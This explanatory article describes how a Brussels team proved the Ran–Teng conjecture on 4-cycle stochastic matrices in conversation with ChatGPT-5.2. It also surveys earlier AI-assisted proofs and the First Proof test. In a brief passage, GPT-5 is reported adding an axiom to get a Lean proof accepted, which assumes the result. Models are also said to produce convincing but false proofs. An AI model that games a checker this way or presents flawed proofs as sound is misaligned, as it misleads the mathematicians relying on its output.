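# Vibe-proving: how a Brussels team proved the Ran–Teng conjecture in conversation with ChatGPT-5.2

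## The question Ran and Teng left open in 2024

In February 2026, five researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) described how they had proved an open conjecture in matrix theory in conversation with ChatGPT-5.2, a language model available to any paying subscriber. In *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs*, Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues (2026) called the method vibe-proving, meaning the development of a theorem through sustained conversation rather than a single request and answer. They published seven of the chats and four successive drafts of the proof. The conjecture came from a 2024 paper by the mathematicians A. C. M. Ran and Z. E. Teng and concerns the eigenvalues of a small family of 4×4 matrices.

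### Markov chains and complex eigenvalues

A row-stochastic matrix is a square table of nonnegative numbers in which each row sums to 1. It describes a Markov chain, a system that moves among n states in discrete steps, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j.

An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ for which some nonzero vector f satisfies Af = λf. For a Markov chain, f assigns a score to each state, and the i-th entry of Af is the expected score one step after the chain was in state i. Af = λf therefore means that, from every state, the expected score after one step is λ times the current score. *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), a later paper by two of the team, explains that after t steps the factor is λ to the power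 t. If every state has the same score, the expected score never changes, so 1 is an eigenvalue of every row-stochastic matrix. No eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, because the absolute value of an average of scores cannot exceed the largest absolute value among them.

A real matrix can have nonreal eigenvalues, which come in pairs a + ib and a − ib. Write such a number as ρ(cos ϑ + i sin ϑ), where ρ is its distance from 0 and ϑ is its angle. Multiplying by it scales a quantity by ρ and rotates it by ϑ. So a nonreal eigenvalue with ρ below 1 corresponds to a damped oscillation, in which some effect of the starting state returns every 360°/ϑ steps, weaker each time. Kirkland, Laffey and Šmigoc (2020) write in *The Karpelevič Region Revisited* that the subject has a large literature partly because the eigenvalues determine how fast a chain settles down, or whether it settles at all.

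### The region Karpelevich found

In 1937 Kolmogorov asked for the exact set of complex numbers that occur as an eigenvalue of some n×n row-stochastic matrix. Dmitriev and Dynkin gave a partial answer in 1946, using an argument about angles that the Brussels team later borrowed. Karpelevich gave the full answer in 1951, in a form that Johnson and Paparella call unwieldy in *A matricial view of the Karpelevič Theorem* (2016). The set of all eigenvalues of the matrices in a family is called the family's spectral region, and K4 is the spectral region of the 4×4 row-stochastic matrices.

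K4 lies inside the unit circle and touches it at six points: 1, −1, i, −i and the two nonreal cube roots of 1, which are −1/2 ± (√3/2)i. Setting n = 4 in Karpelevich's theorem, as Kirkland and colleagues state it, gives the upper half of the boundary in three pieces:

- a straight segment from 1 to i, on the line a + b = 1;
- a curve from i to the cube root −1/2 + (√3/2)i, made of solutions of λ⁴ = (1−s)λ + s as s goes from 1 down to 0;
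- a curve from that cube root to −1, made of solutions of (λ² − 1 + s)² = s²λ as s again goes from 1 to 0.

The lower half is the mirror image. The straight piece agrees with an older inequality of Dmitriev and Dynkin, which Johnson, Marijuán and colleagues (2017) include in their survey. Every nonreal eigenvalue a + ib of an n×n row-stochastic matrix satisfies a + |b| tan(π/n) ≤ 1, which becomes a + |b| ≤ 1 when n = 4.

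### What changes when some moves are forbidden

A number belongs to K4 if it is an eigenvalue of at least one four-state transition matrix, no matter which of the matrix's entries are positive. But many chains allow only certain moves, so the entries for the other moves must be zero. Verbeken and Ginis point out that knowing the full region does not settle which of its points remain possible under such restrictions. For example, one matrix that has a non-real cube root of 1 as an eigenvalue sends state 1 to state 2, state 2 to state 3 and state 3 back to state 1, while state 4 stays where it is. If the move from 3 to 1 is forbidden, that matrix is ruled out, but this does not determine whether another permitted matrix has the same eigenvalue.

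Restrictions like this can make the problem harder. For example, when the columns must sum to 1 as well as the rows, the single-eigenvalue question was still unsolved beyond n = 4 when Johnson and colleagues wrote their survey. A natural conjecture is true up to n = 4 but false at n = 5.

Ran and Teng (2024), in *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in dimension three*, worked on restrictions of the first kind. The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem is to decide which lists of n numbers can be the eigenvalues of an n×n matrix with no negative entries. Ran and Teng added the condition that certain entries, fixed in advance, must be zero. They analysed the 3×3 case in full but, according to their abstract, made only "some remarks" on dimension four. Those remarks include the conjecture that the Brussels team took up.

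It concerns matrices of this form, which the team came to call 4-cycle matrices:

```
α1      1−α1    0       0
0       α2      1−α2    0
0       0       α3      1−α3
1−α4    0       0       α4
```

The four states form a ring. In state i, the chain either stays put, with probability αi, or moves to the next state, with state 1 following state 4. It spends an average of 1/(1−αi) steps in state i before leaving. Verbeken and Ginis connect these matrices to chemical reaction cycles in which a molecule passes through a fixed series of forms in only one direction.

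The zeros make the eigenvalue equation unusually short. A determinant is a sum over the ways of picking one entry from each row and each column, and here only two of those ways avoid the forced zeros: take the four diagonal entries, or take the four entries that lead round the ring. The eigenvalues are therefore the solutions of

(λ−α1)(λ−α2)(λ−α3)(λ−α4) = (1−α1)(1−α2)(1−α3)(1−α4).

The spectral region was already known for a ring of three states, and its shape is a useful guide to the four-state case. The right part of its upper boundary is the straight segment from 1 to the cube root of unity −1/2 + (√3/2)i, which comes from matrices in which all states wait with equal probability. The left part comes from matrices in which only one state can wait, with probability α. Dividing out the eigenvalue 1 leaves the equation λ² + (1−α)λ + (1−α) = 0. Its roots are conjugates a ± bi with sum −(1−α)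 and product 1−α, so a² + b² = −2a, which is a circle of radius 1 around −1. The boundary follows this circle from the cube root to 0.

For four states, K4 already gave the right edge, a + |b| ≤ 1, but the left side was unresolved. Johnson and colleagues cite a bound by Kellogg and Stephens that accounts for which moves a chain permits. It replaces n in the tangent inequality with the length of the longest circuit that visits no state twice. On the 4-cycle that length is 4, so the bound is again a + |b| ≤ 1, which leaves the left side open.

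### Conjecture 20

Ran and Teng's proposal for the left side uses one polynomial:

G(a,b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b².

With it they defined a region R, consisting of all a + ib in K4 for which a > 0 and G(a,b) > 0. Conjecture 20, as Verbeken and colleagues reproduce it, takes any irreducible 4-cycle matrix whose parameters α1 to α4 are strictly between 0 and 1, and places all its nonreal eigenvalues in R. (Irreducible means that the chain can get from every state to every other. On the ring this is automatic as long as every αi is below 1.)

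The polynomial looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. Take the matrices in which only the first state can wait, so that α1 = α and the other three parameters are 0. The eigenvalue equation becomes λ⁴ − αλ³ + α − 1 = 0. Divide out the eigenvalue 1 and write c for 1 − α, and what remains is

λ³ + c(λ² + λ + 1) = 0, or c = −λ³/(λ² + λ + 1).

Since c is a real number, λ³ times the complex conjugate of λ² + λ + 1 must have imaginary part zero. For λ = a + ib that imaginary part is b times

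|λ|⁴ + 2a|λ|² + 3a² − b²,

and this is exactly G(a,b) multiplied out. Vagenende, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Region of 4-Cycle Stochastic Matrices*, reach the same curve by solving for α directly. When α is 0 the eigenvalue in the upper half-plane is i, and as α approaches 1 it moves towards 0. On the way the curve bulges to the right as far as a = 1/6, which it reaches at α = 5/6. The proposed region in the upper half-plane is roughly the triangle with corners 0, 1 and i, with a bite taken out of its left side.

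Ran and Teng had proved that the matrices with one waiting state produce the curve G = 0, but not that this curve is the left boundary, which would mean that no choice of the four parameters puts an eigenvalue beyond it. They supported that claim with what Verbeken and colleagues describe as substantial numerical evidence. This evidence had some value, since a single eigenvalue beyond the curve would have disproved the conjecture. But the four parameters vary continuously, so infinitely many matrices remained untested, and those closest to violating the conjecture are at the edge of the permitted range. The matrices that produce the curve have three parameters equal to 0, so they fall just outside the family in the conjecture, though members of the family can come arbitrarily close to them. This is also why the conjecture has G > 0 rather than G ≥ 0.

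Polar coordinates turn the conjecture into a statement about oscillations. Put a = ρ cos ϑ and b = ρ sin ϑ, and G divided by ρ² becomes (ρ + cos ϑ)² + 3cos²ϑ − 1. The condition a > 0 means that no oscillation turns by 90° or more per step. For angles up to 60° the polynomial is positive whatever ρ is, so it excludes nothing. Between 60° and 90° it is positive only when

ρ > √(1 − 3cos²ϑ) − cos ϑ,

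and the right-hand side climbs from 0 at 60° to 1 at 90°. The faster the oscillation turns, the more slowly it has to fade. That is plausible for this kind of chain. It can advance by at most one state per tick, so to turn by nearly a quarter of a circle each step it has to move on nearly every time, and a chain that moves on nearly every time has little randomness left to blur the rhythm.

### Three numbers to try

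When all four parameters are 1/2, the eigenvalue equation is (λ − 1/2)⁴ = (1/2)⁴, so λ − 1/2 is half of 1, i, −1 or −i, and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5 + 0.5i, 0 and 0.5 − 0.5i. The second has a + b = 1 and lies on the right edge. Its angle is 45° and its absolute value is about 0.707, so the oscillation repeats every eight steps and shrinks to a sixteenth of its size in that time. A full circuit also takes eight steps on average, since the chain spends an average of two steps in each state. If all four parameters equal 1 − x instead, one eigenvalue is 1 − x + ix, and as x runs from 0 to 1 these points fill the segment from 1 to i. The same matrices have the real eigenvalue 1 − 2x, which takes every value between −1 and 1, so no conjecture was needed for the real eigenvalues.

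Now suppose the chain can wait only in the first state, with α1 = 1/2 and the rest 0. After division by λ − 1, the equation is 2λ³ + λ² + λ + 1 = 0. It has one real root near −0.739 and a nonreal pair near 0.1195 ± 0.8138i. For the upper root of the pair, b² + a² + a is about 0.7961, and its square is 0.6338. Adding 2a² gives 0.6623, which equals b², so G = 0 and the point is on the left curve. The oscillation turns by about 81.6° per step, and it keeps about 82% of its strength, a good deal more than in the chain with equal waiting.

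The last number is 0.05 + 0.5i. It belongs to K4, as the following matrix shows:

```
0.275   0.5     0.225   0
0       0.275   0.5     0.225
0.225   0       0.275   0.5
0.5     0.225   0       0.275
```

If the four states have scores 1, i, −1 and −i, the expected score one step after state 1 is 0.275 + 0.5i − 0.225, which is 0.05 + 0.5i. The other rows work the same way. But this chain skips a state with probability 0.225, and a 4-cycle matrix has zeros in those positions. For 0.05 + 0.5i, G is 0.3025² + 0.005 − 0.25, about −0.153, so Conjecture 20 excludes it. At its angle of 84.3°, the bound above requires ρ to be more than about 0.886, but here ρ is only about 0.502. On the vertical line a = 0.05, the conjecture rules out every b from about 0.094 to 0.941, leaving values near the real axis and a narrow range just below the right edge at b = 0.95.

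### A containment and a complete description

Under Conjecture 20, every nonreal eigenvalue lies in R, but not every nonreal number in R has to occur as an eigenvalue. The conjecture would still be true if the actual spectral region had holes. The Brussels team aimed to describe the region completely. Verbeken and colleagues had noticed that 4-cycle matrices with equal parameters already produce the right edge of K4. Together with Ran and Teng's curve, that gave them matrices for both edges of the proposed region.

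The theorem they set out to prove also lets the parameters be 0, so the region includes its left edge. Under the theorem, a nonreal eigenvalue a + ib must satisfy 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, a + |b| ≤ 1 and G(a,b) ≥ 0, which is the conjecture with its boundary included. The theorem adds a new converse, that every point strictly inside the region is an eigenvalue of at least one 4-cycle matrix. It also specifies the matrices that produce the two edges. In the finished version of May 2026, Vagenende and colleagues add the real interval from −1 to 1, which completes the family's spectral region.

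To show that a number belongs to the region, it is enough to find four parameters and check one equation. Showing that a number such as 0.05 + 0.5i lies outside the region requires ruling out every choice of the four parameters, and Ran and Teng had only numerical evidence for this.

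## Proving by conversation before February 2026

Ruling out every choice of the four parameters requires a general argument, which the Brussels team developed in conversation with ChatGPT-5.2. They called this vibe-proving, after vibe-coding, in which a programmer describes in ordinary language what a program should do and a language model writes the code.

Verbeken and colleagues also stress that the comparison with programming fails when the result has to be checked. Someone who has vibe-coded a sorting program can run it on a few lists without reading the code. A successful run doesn't establish that the program sorts every list, but a crash or a wrong answer shows at once that something is broken. A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose has no such "runtime oracle", as they call it, so somebody has to check each step, and a single hidden gap can invalidate the whole argument.

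Such gaps are easy to overlook. The step from x < y to x² < y² is valid when both numbers are nonnegative, but it fails for −3 and 2, because 9 is greater than 4. A proof that squares an inequality without checking the signs reads as smoothly as one that checks them. Numerical experiments do not help much either, because if the theorem is true, every example will agree with it even when the proof is flawed.

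### Earlier uses of the words

The phrase "vibe proving" was already in use, with two nearly opposite meanings, one of them a complaint. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, used it that way in *Can machines think logically?*, a talk that the archive of the *APL Colloquium* at Johns Hopkins APL dates to 5 June 2025. The phrase headed a slide about "a clearly written argument with a subtle error" and a false conclusion. Earlier in the talk, she said that one of her students had asked Google's Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices (those whose transpose is their inverse) form a subspace of the square matrices. Gemini defined both terms correctly and answered yes. But a subspace must contain the sum of any two of its members, and adding the identity matrix, which is orthogonal, to itself gives a matrix that is not. Riehl, who edits a journal in a field of long, technical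 papers, asked how mathematicians could defend their literature against text of this kind.

Three months later, users of Lean gave the words a more positive meaning. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, a test that ordinary proofs lack. In the forum thread *Vibe Proving* (West, 2025), a newcomer to Lean described letting GPT-5 make a small change to a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again until no errors remained. The thread originally used the term "vibe proofing". Eric Wieser thought this sounded like making Lean resistant to AI-written code and suggested "vibe proving", by analogy with vibe coding, so West renamed the thread.

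Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the user intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in the thread that he would not trust a machine to judge that. Another participant noticed that GPT-5 tended to add an axiom when it could not prove something, which amounts to assuming the result. Rye Howard-Stone disliked the word "vibes" because it implied that users had no idea what the model was giving them, and proposed "nanny-proving" instead.

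One contributor to the thread, posting as Mr Proof, had tried something closer to the later Brussels method. He used the ordinary GPT in a browser, without Lean, and asked it to reduce a proposition to a few simpler unproved ones, then do the same with each of those. He said it "made up a load of stuff".

Both meanings persisted. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a November 2025 thread on the same forum, Timothy Chow wrote that Riehl was worried about "vibe proving" producing large amounts of convincing but incorrect mathematics. Riehl then used the phrase in this sense herself. The Lean meaning was still in use in May 2026, when de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, applied it to a prize problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that Alexeev and Mixon had resolved with a Lean proof written by ChatGPT. The Brussels definition differs from both. It emphasizes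 sustained conversation, requires no proof assistant, and describes a way of working, whether or not the result is correct.

Participants in the November discussion also asked what such a proof would be worth. In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl had proposed that mathematicians should not accept an AI-generated text as a proof until a proof assistant had accepted a formal version and expert referees had vetted both. Chow saw no clear distinction between human and AI-generated proofs, and he feared that a burdensome requirement would encourage people to hide their use of AI. Jason Rute asked about proofs that originate with a model but that the human author fully understands, as the Brussels team later presented. Riehl replied that much depends on how easy the argument is in retrospect, and favoured supplementary formal proofs of the most delicate parts. Verbeken and colleagues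 did not attempt to formalise their proof, so it relies on human checking alone.

In December 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues used a similar name, *Vibe Reasoning*, for a paper on Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which autonomous AI systems had publicly failed to solve. They used GPT-5 to explore and Gemini 3 Pro to write the proof, let the models run Python code and keep notes in files, and reached the correct answer, 2112, with a proof. Their prompts began as hints about this problem and ended as general instructions that could be reused on others. They concluded that the models already had the necessary knowledge and lacked only the ability to recognize when to apply it. Unlike an open conjecture, which may be false, an Olympiad problem is guaranteed to have a fairly short solution.

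### The Erdős problems

Erdős, who died in 1996, left thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which became an informal test of what language models could do with open problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the problems suited the models because most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models were comparatively strong, and because they range from minor to very hard.

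Most of the first successes came from finding old results. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked ChatGPT about Erdős Problem 339, which looked too easy to be open, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found solutions to nine more problems in the same way, and partial solutions to eleven. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that by 12 February 2026 AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mainly through such searches. In at least two cases a model had produced an original, valid proof of an unsolved problem with little human input. No major mathematics journal had yet published a peer-reviewed proof that cited the use of a language model.

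People could not always tell which kind of success they had achieved. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price posted a proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning, believing it was the first that a language model had found entirely on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic, to certify the argument.

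According to Quanta Magazine, Price asked a chatbot for a solution, gave that solution to a fresh instance to check, and repeated the process until something workable emerged. The Brussels team's loop of generating, refereeing and repairing is essentially the same. Unlike the Brussels team, Price by his own account did not know enough mathematics to verify his solutions, and Barreto helped him find mathematicians who would.

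In January 2026, a team of 24 researchers led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They solved four, well under one per cent, and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Someone who brings a single conjecture to a chatbot can't pick out the successes afterwards from a list of hundreds. But DeepMind's success rate comes from a systematic sweep, so it is weak evidence of how far a specialist might get by working on one problem for weeks.

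### A test without human help

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions under the name *First Proof* to find out whether AI systems could answer research-level questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop" (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each question came from the research of one of the organisers, who had solved it with a proof of about five pages or less and had not put the answer online. They posted the answers encrypted and gave everyone about a week to try the questions.

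The organisers had already tested many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. To keep the protocol clear, they allowed each system one attempt per question, with no follow-up. They wrote that they expected further interaction, which vibe-proving depends on, to "coax" better answers out of the systems.

In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reports that only two of the proofs from these trials were correct, for the ninth and tenth questions. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A sketch for the first question was also available in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models failed to fill in the gaps.

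Howlett reports that the rules of the challenge disallowed human mathematical input or prodding. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, explained that once humans are involved, it is hard to judge how much of a proof is theirs. However, *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the February round as an informal experiment in which the organisers enforced no rules on how people engaged with the problems and graded no solutions. Nature notes that nobody could independently check whether the systems had received help.

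The boundary between human and machine work was blurred in OpenAI's entry. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company says that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked an internal model to expand or clarify proofs after experts had commented, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. The mathematics blog Silicon Reckoner, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, called this input strictly against the rules. OpenAI first thought six of its ten proofs were probably correct, then withdrew that judgement on the second problem, leaving five.

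After experts had studied the submissions for longer, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's proofs and six by Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared correct, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Google's team said that no human had intervened. Together, the two companies had at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten questions. Publicly available models had solved two in the organisers' trials, and outside groups who linked several models to catch one another's mistakes solved only one more.

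For someone with an ordinary account, then, the fully automatic route looked much less promising than it did for the companies. Wrong answers also took a lot of work to deal with. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was not an organiser, said the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their successes. They would overstate a published result, or make a decisive mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Finding such a mistake takes somebody who knows the field, as the people using ChatGPT in the Brussels project did.

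### An ordinary subscription and a public record

Verbeken and colleagues argue that the Erdős and benchmark results show what specialised systems can do but leave open the practical question of whether individual researchers can make substantial mathematical progress with a consumer model if they verify the work themselves. This slightly overstates the contrast with specialised systems, since Barreto and Price had also used a publicly available model, and Bloom was surprised that most of the new Erdős results in early 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates rather than company laboratories. The Brussels team could add a case in which specialists took a conjecture from their own field, worked on it in ordinary chats, and took responsibility for checking every step.

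The paper mentions a "consumer subscription" but does not name the plan. OpenAI's standard paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, cost $20 a month when the company announced it in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), and the help page *What is ChatGPT Plus* listed the same price in mid-2026. If the team used Plus, the subscription was a small expense compared with the time of people able to find the model's mistakes.

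The Brussels team also wanted outsiders to be able to follow the work from beginning to end. Terence Tao had argued for this in the November forum discussion, suggesting that mathematicians share their prompts and conversations with a model as well as the final output. Niels Voss objected that publishing every conversation would be like publishing one's whole search history, most of it noise. Chow similarly pointed out that human mathematicians leave most wrong turns out of their papers because a complete account would be harder to read. The team settled on a selection of chats and drafts, which lets readers trace an error from the draft where it occurs to the one that corrects it.

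Others were also publishing their conversations. Abouzaid and colleagues had asked First Proof participants to share complete transcripts if they could, and *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) prints excerpts from about 48 hours of prompts by one person directing several AI systems. OpenAI instead added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate its staff's exchanges with the model. The Brussels team's links lead to real chats, but its first conversations, with the earlier ChatGPT-5.1, are missing because the team had not kept them. It had to rerun the opening prompts in ChatGPT-5.2.

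## The first chats: a target theorem, a hint and a strategy

The Brussels project began as casual testing. Brecht Verbeken, a postdoctoral researcher, had "long suspected" that ChatGPT could help him prove unsolved problems, he said in VUB's *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*. The first chats, now lost, used ChatGPT-5.1 (Thinking), a version that reasons at length before it answers. The reruns in ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking) became Transcripts 1 and 2. Transcript 1 contains the setup prompt, a roadmap for the proof and follow-up algebra checks that the model ran in Python. Transcript 2 contains what Verbeken and colleagues call a "hypercritical review".

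Two of the seven published conversations are therefore reconstructions, and the project involved more than seven chats. This matters most for understanding how the strategy first arose. Language models generate text partly at random, so even ChatGPT-5.1 would probably have answered the same prompts differently a second time, and the reruns used its successor. The reruns are good evidence of what ChatGPT-5.2 could do with these prompts, but readers have only the team's account of what ChatGPT-5.1 produced and how many attempts it took.

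### What the team supplied

The team started by giving the model Ran and Teng's paper, the observation that the right edge of the region was already known, a full statement of the theorem to be proved, and a pointer to the method Dmitriev and Dynkin used in 1946.

The theorem statement gave the answer in advance. The version at the top of the first full draft already contains the three conditions on a nonreal eigenvalue, the converse and the matrices for both edges. Without such a statement, someone would first have had to find the region, which is a different kind of problem from proving that a given region is correct. Ran and Teng's numerical evidence also made it unlikely that the statement was false.

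The hint about a method narrowed the search further. According to a short history in *Eigenvalues of Doubly-Stochastic Matrices* (2017), Dmitriev and Dynkin found the spectral regions of n×n row-stochastic matrices for n = 2 to 5 in *On characteristic roots of stochastic matrices* (1946).

One of their theorems, which Bouthat (2025) states in lecture slides, describes the problem geometrically. The scores of the n states are points in the complex plane, and the smallest convex polygon containing them is the set of all their weighted averages. Multiplying every point of this polygon by λ rotates and rescales it. Some row-stochastic matrix has λ as an eigenvalue with these scores exactly when the new polygon fits inside the old one, because λ times each state's score must equal the expected score one step later, which is a weighted average of the original scores.

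The 4-cycle is even simpler because from state k the chain can only stay or move to the next state. So λ times the score of state k must lie on the line segment between the scores of those two states. The trigonometric method turns this into a problem about angles with a fixed sum.

Verbeken and colleagues list reliance on a known method among the limitations of their study. They say the proof stayed within a classical template, and the model's main contribution was assembling that template and adapting it to the 4-cycle matrices.

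### From one equation to four angles

Suppose that λ = a + ib is an eigenvalue of a 4-cycle matrix and that b > 0. (The case b < 0 follows because nonreal eigenvalues come in mirror-image pairs.) Then λ satisfies the product equation

(λ−α1)(λ−α2)(λ−α3)(λ−α4) = (1−α1)(1−α2)(1−α3)(1−α4),

which is the eigenvalue equation obtained earlier from the determinant.

The drafts change the notation at this point. They write z for λ − 1 and tk for 1 − αk, which is the probability of leaving state k. Then λ − αk equals z + tk, and the equation becomes

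(z+t1)(z+t2)(z+t3)(z+t4) = t1·t2·t3·t4,

where each tk is greater than 0 and at most 1.

Now let uk = Arg(z+tk), the angle of the complex number λ − αk. Geometrically, uk is the direction from αk, a point on the real axis between 0 and 1, to λ, measured anticlockwise from the positive real axis. When αk is 0, this angle is m = Arg λ. As αk increases towards 1, the angle grows towards M = Arg(λ−1). Each permitted αk corresponds to exactly one angle in the interval [m,M), which includes m but not M because αk can be 0 but not 1.

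Two complex numbers are equal when their angles agree up to full turns and their absolute values are the same, so the product equation splits into two conditions. The right-hand side is a positive real number, so the four angles on the left must add up to a whole number of full turns. Each angle is between 0 and π (180°), so their sum is between 0 and 4π. The only full number of turns in that range is one, and therefore

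u1 + u2 + u3 + u4 = 2π.

For the absolute values, the four numbers |z+tk| must have the same product as the four numbers tk. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Define

F(u) = log|z + t(u)| − log t(u),

where t(u) is the value of t that belongs to the angle u. The second condition is then

F(u1) + F(u2) + F(u3) + F(u4) = 0.

F is the logarithm of the ratio of αk's distance from λ to its distance from 1. The second condition therefore requires the four ratios to multiply to 1.

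All these steps can be reversed. Four angles in [m,M) that satisfy both conditions determine the four values of αk, and these values satisfy the product equation. So a nonreal λ in the upper half-plane is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix exactly when four such angles exist.

The chain that waits only in its first state, with α1 = 1/2 and the other three parameters equal to 0, illustrates the criterion. Its eigenvalue λ is about 0.1195 + 0.8138i. λ is at an angle of about 81.65° from 0 and about 115.06° from 1/2, and three times the first angle plus the second is 360°. The ratio of distances is about 0.8225 for each parameter at 0 and about 1.797 for the parameter at 1/2, and 0.8225³ × 1.797 is 1, up to rounding.

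### Why the extreme values are enough

The criterion still involves infinitely many choices of angles. What makes it useful is that only the smallest and largest possible sums matter.

In the drafts, P is the set of all lists of four angles in [m,M) that add up to 2π, and Ψ is the sum of the four values of F. P is convex, meaning that the straight path between any two lists in P stays in P. Ψ changes continuously along such a path, so if it is negative at one end and positive at the other, it equals 0 somewhere in between. At that point the criterion gives an eigenvalue.

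This makes the same calculation work for both halves of the theorem. If Ψ is positive everywhere on P, or negative everywhere, λ is not an eigenvalue. If Ψ takes both signs, λ is an eigenvalue for some choice of parameters, even if nobody has calculated them.

For example, λ = 0.3 + 0.4i is strictly inside the proposed region. If all four parameters equal 0.3, each angle is 90° and each ratio is 0.4/0.7, so the product of the ratios is about 0.107. If α1 is instead 0.99, and the other three parameters share the value that keeps the angle sum at 360°, the ratio for α1 is almost 80 and the product of all four is about 10. Somewhere between these two cases the product is exactly 1. The proof needs only the change from below 1 to above 1, but here the point is easy to find numerically, at α1 ≈ 0.906 with the others at about 0.163.

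The angle sum alone gives a first restriction on λ. If four angles add up to 360°, their average is 90°, so 90° must lie in [m,M). Here m ≤ 90° means a ≥ 0, and M > 90° means a < 1. This rules out every nonreal eigenvalue in the left half of the plane, a large part of K4.

### The smallest sum and the right edge

The next step depends on the shape of F. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, and strictly convex if the line stays above the graph except at its endpoints. The bowl-shaped curve of x² is an example. A function is strictly convex wherever its second derivative is positive.

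The first draft states the second derivative of F as the result of "a direct computation", and the third draft works it out over many lines. Elementary geometry gives the same result quickly. The points αk, λ and 1 form a triangle. Its angle at αk is uk, its angle at 1 is π − M, and its angle at λ is M − uk. By the law of sines, the ratio of the distances from αk to λ and from αk to 1 is sin M / sin(M−uk), so

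F(u) = log sin M − log sin(M−u).

Differentiating twice gives 1/sin²(M−u), which is positive for every u in [m,M). The drafts have this expression in a more complicated form.

F is defined only for angles below M, because above M, t(u) is negative and has no real logarithm. The first draft and the finished paper by Vagenende and colleagues both wrongly describe F as strictly convex for all angles between 0 and π. This small slip doesn't affect the result, because the proof uses F only on [m,M).

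Jensen's inequality applies convexity to averages. For a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. For example, the average of 1² and 3² is 5, while the square of the average of 1 and 3 is 4. The four angles always average π/2, so for every list in P

F(u1) + F(u2) + F(u3) + F(u4) ≥ 4F(π/2).

Equality holds when all four angles are π/2, so the right-hand side is the smallest value that Ψ can take. It is easy to calculate. The angle π/2 belongs to the point directly below λ, where αk = a. The distance from there to λ is b, and the distance to 1 is 1 − a, which gives

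F(π/2) = log(b/(1−a)).

If λ is an eigenvalue, Ψ equals 0 for some list, so the smallest value of Ψ cannot be positive. Hence F(π/2) ≤ 0, which means a + b ≤ 1. Replacing b by |b| covers the lower half-plane.

For 0.6 + 0.6i, the smallest possible product of the four ratios is (0.6/0.4)⁴, about 5.06. The product therefore cannot equal 1, so 0.6 + 0.6i is not an eigenvalue of any 4-cycle matrix. Matrices with equal parameters produce the right edge because Jensen's inequality for a strictly convex function is an equality only when the angles are equal.

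### The largest sum and the excluded angle

A point to the left of Ran and Teng's curve fails for the opposite reason, which is that every permitted list makes Ψ negative. Ruling the point out requires an upper bound on Ψ, but Jensen's inequality gives only a lower bound.

The sum of a convex function over numbers with a fixed total grows as the numbers spread apart. Squares again show the pattern: 2² + 2² is 8, 1² + 3² is 10 and 0² + 4² is 16. Majorization makes "more spread out" precise for longer lists. Take two lists of four numbers with the same total, and arrange each from largest to smallest. The first list majorizes the second if

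- its largest number is at least as large as the other's,
- the sum of its two largest numbers is at least as large,
- and so is the sum of its three largest.

Karamata's inequality then states that, if F is convex on an interval containing all the numbers in both lists, the sum of F over the first list is at least the sum of F over the second. Jensen's inequality is the special case where the four numbers in the second list are equal.

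To find the largest Ψ, one therefore looks for a permitted list that majorizes all the others. No angle can be smaller than m. The most spread-out arrangement sets three angles to m and gives everything that remains to the fourth, which is then U = 2π − 3m. In terms of the matrix, an angle of m means αk = 0, so this is a chain that can wait in only one state, the kind that produces Ran and Teng's curve. The list (U, m, m, m) majorizes every other list in P, because any list whose angles are all at least m has partial sums no larger than U, U + m and U + 2m. If the list is itself permitted, Karamata's inequality makes

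3F(m) + F(U)

the maximum of Ψ, and requiring this to be at least 0 leads, after some algebra, to G(a,b) ≥ 0.

For 0.05 + 0.5i, the number in K4 that Conjecture 20 excludes, m is about 84.29° and M about 152.24°, so U is about 107.13°, which is below M. With all four angles at 90°, the product of the ratios is about 0.0767. The list 95°, 90°, 90°, 85° gives about 0.0775, and the extreme list (U, m, m, m) gives about 0.0834. So every 4-cycle matrix gives a product between 0.0767 and 0.0834, far below the 1 that an eigenvalue requires. A calculation with three angles at their lower limit replaces a search through all possible values of the four parameters.

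The qualification "if the list is itself permitted" matters because an angle of M would require αk = 1, a state that the chain never leaves, and the theorem excludes such matrices. As αk approaches 1, its distance to 1 shrinks towards 0 but its distance to λ does not, so the ratio grows without limit and F tends to infinity.

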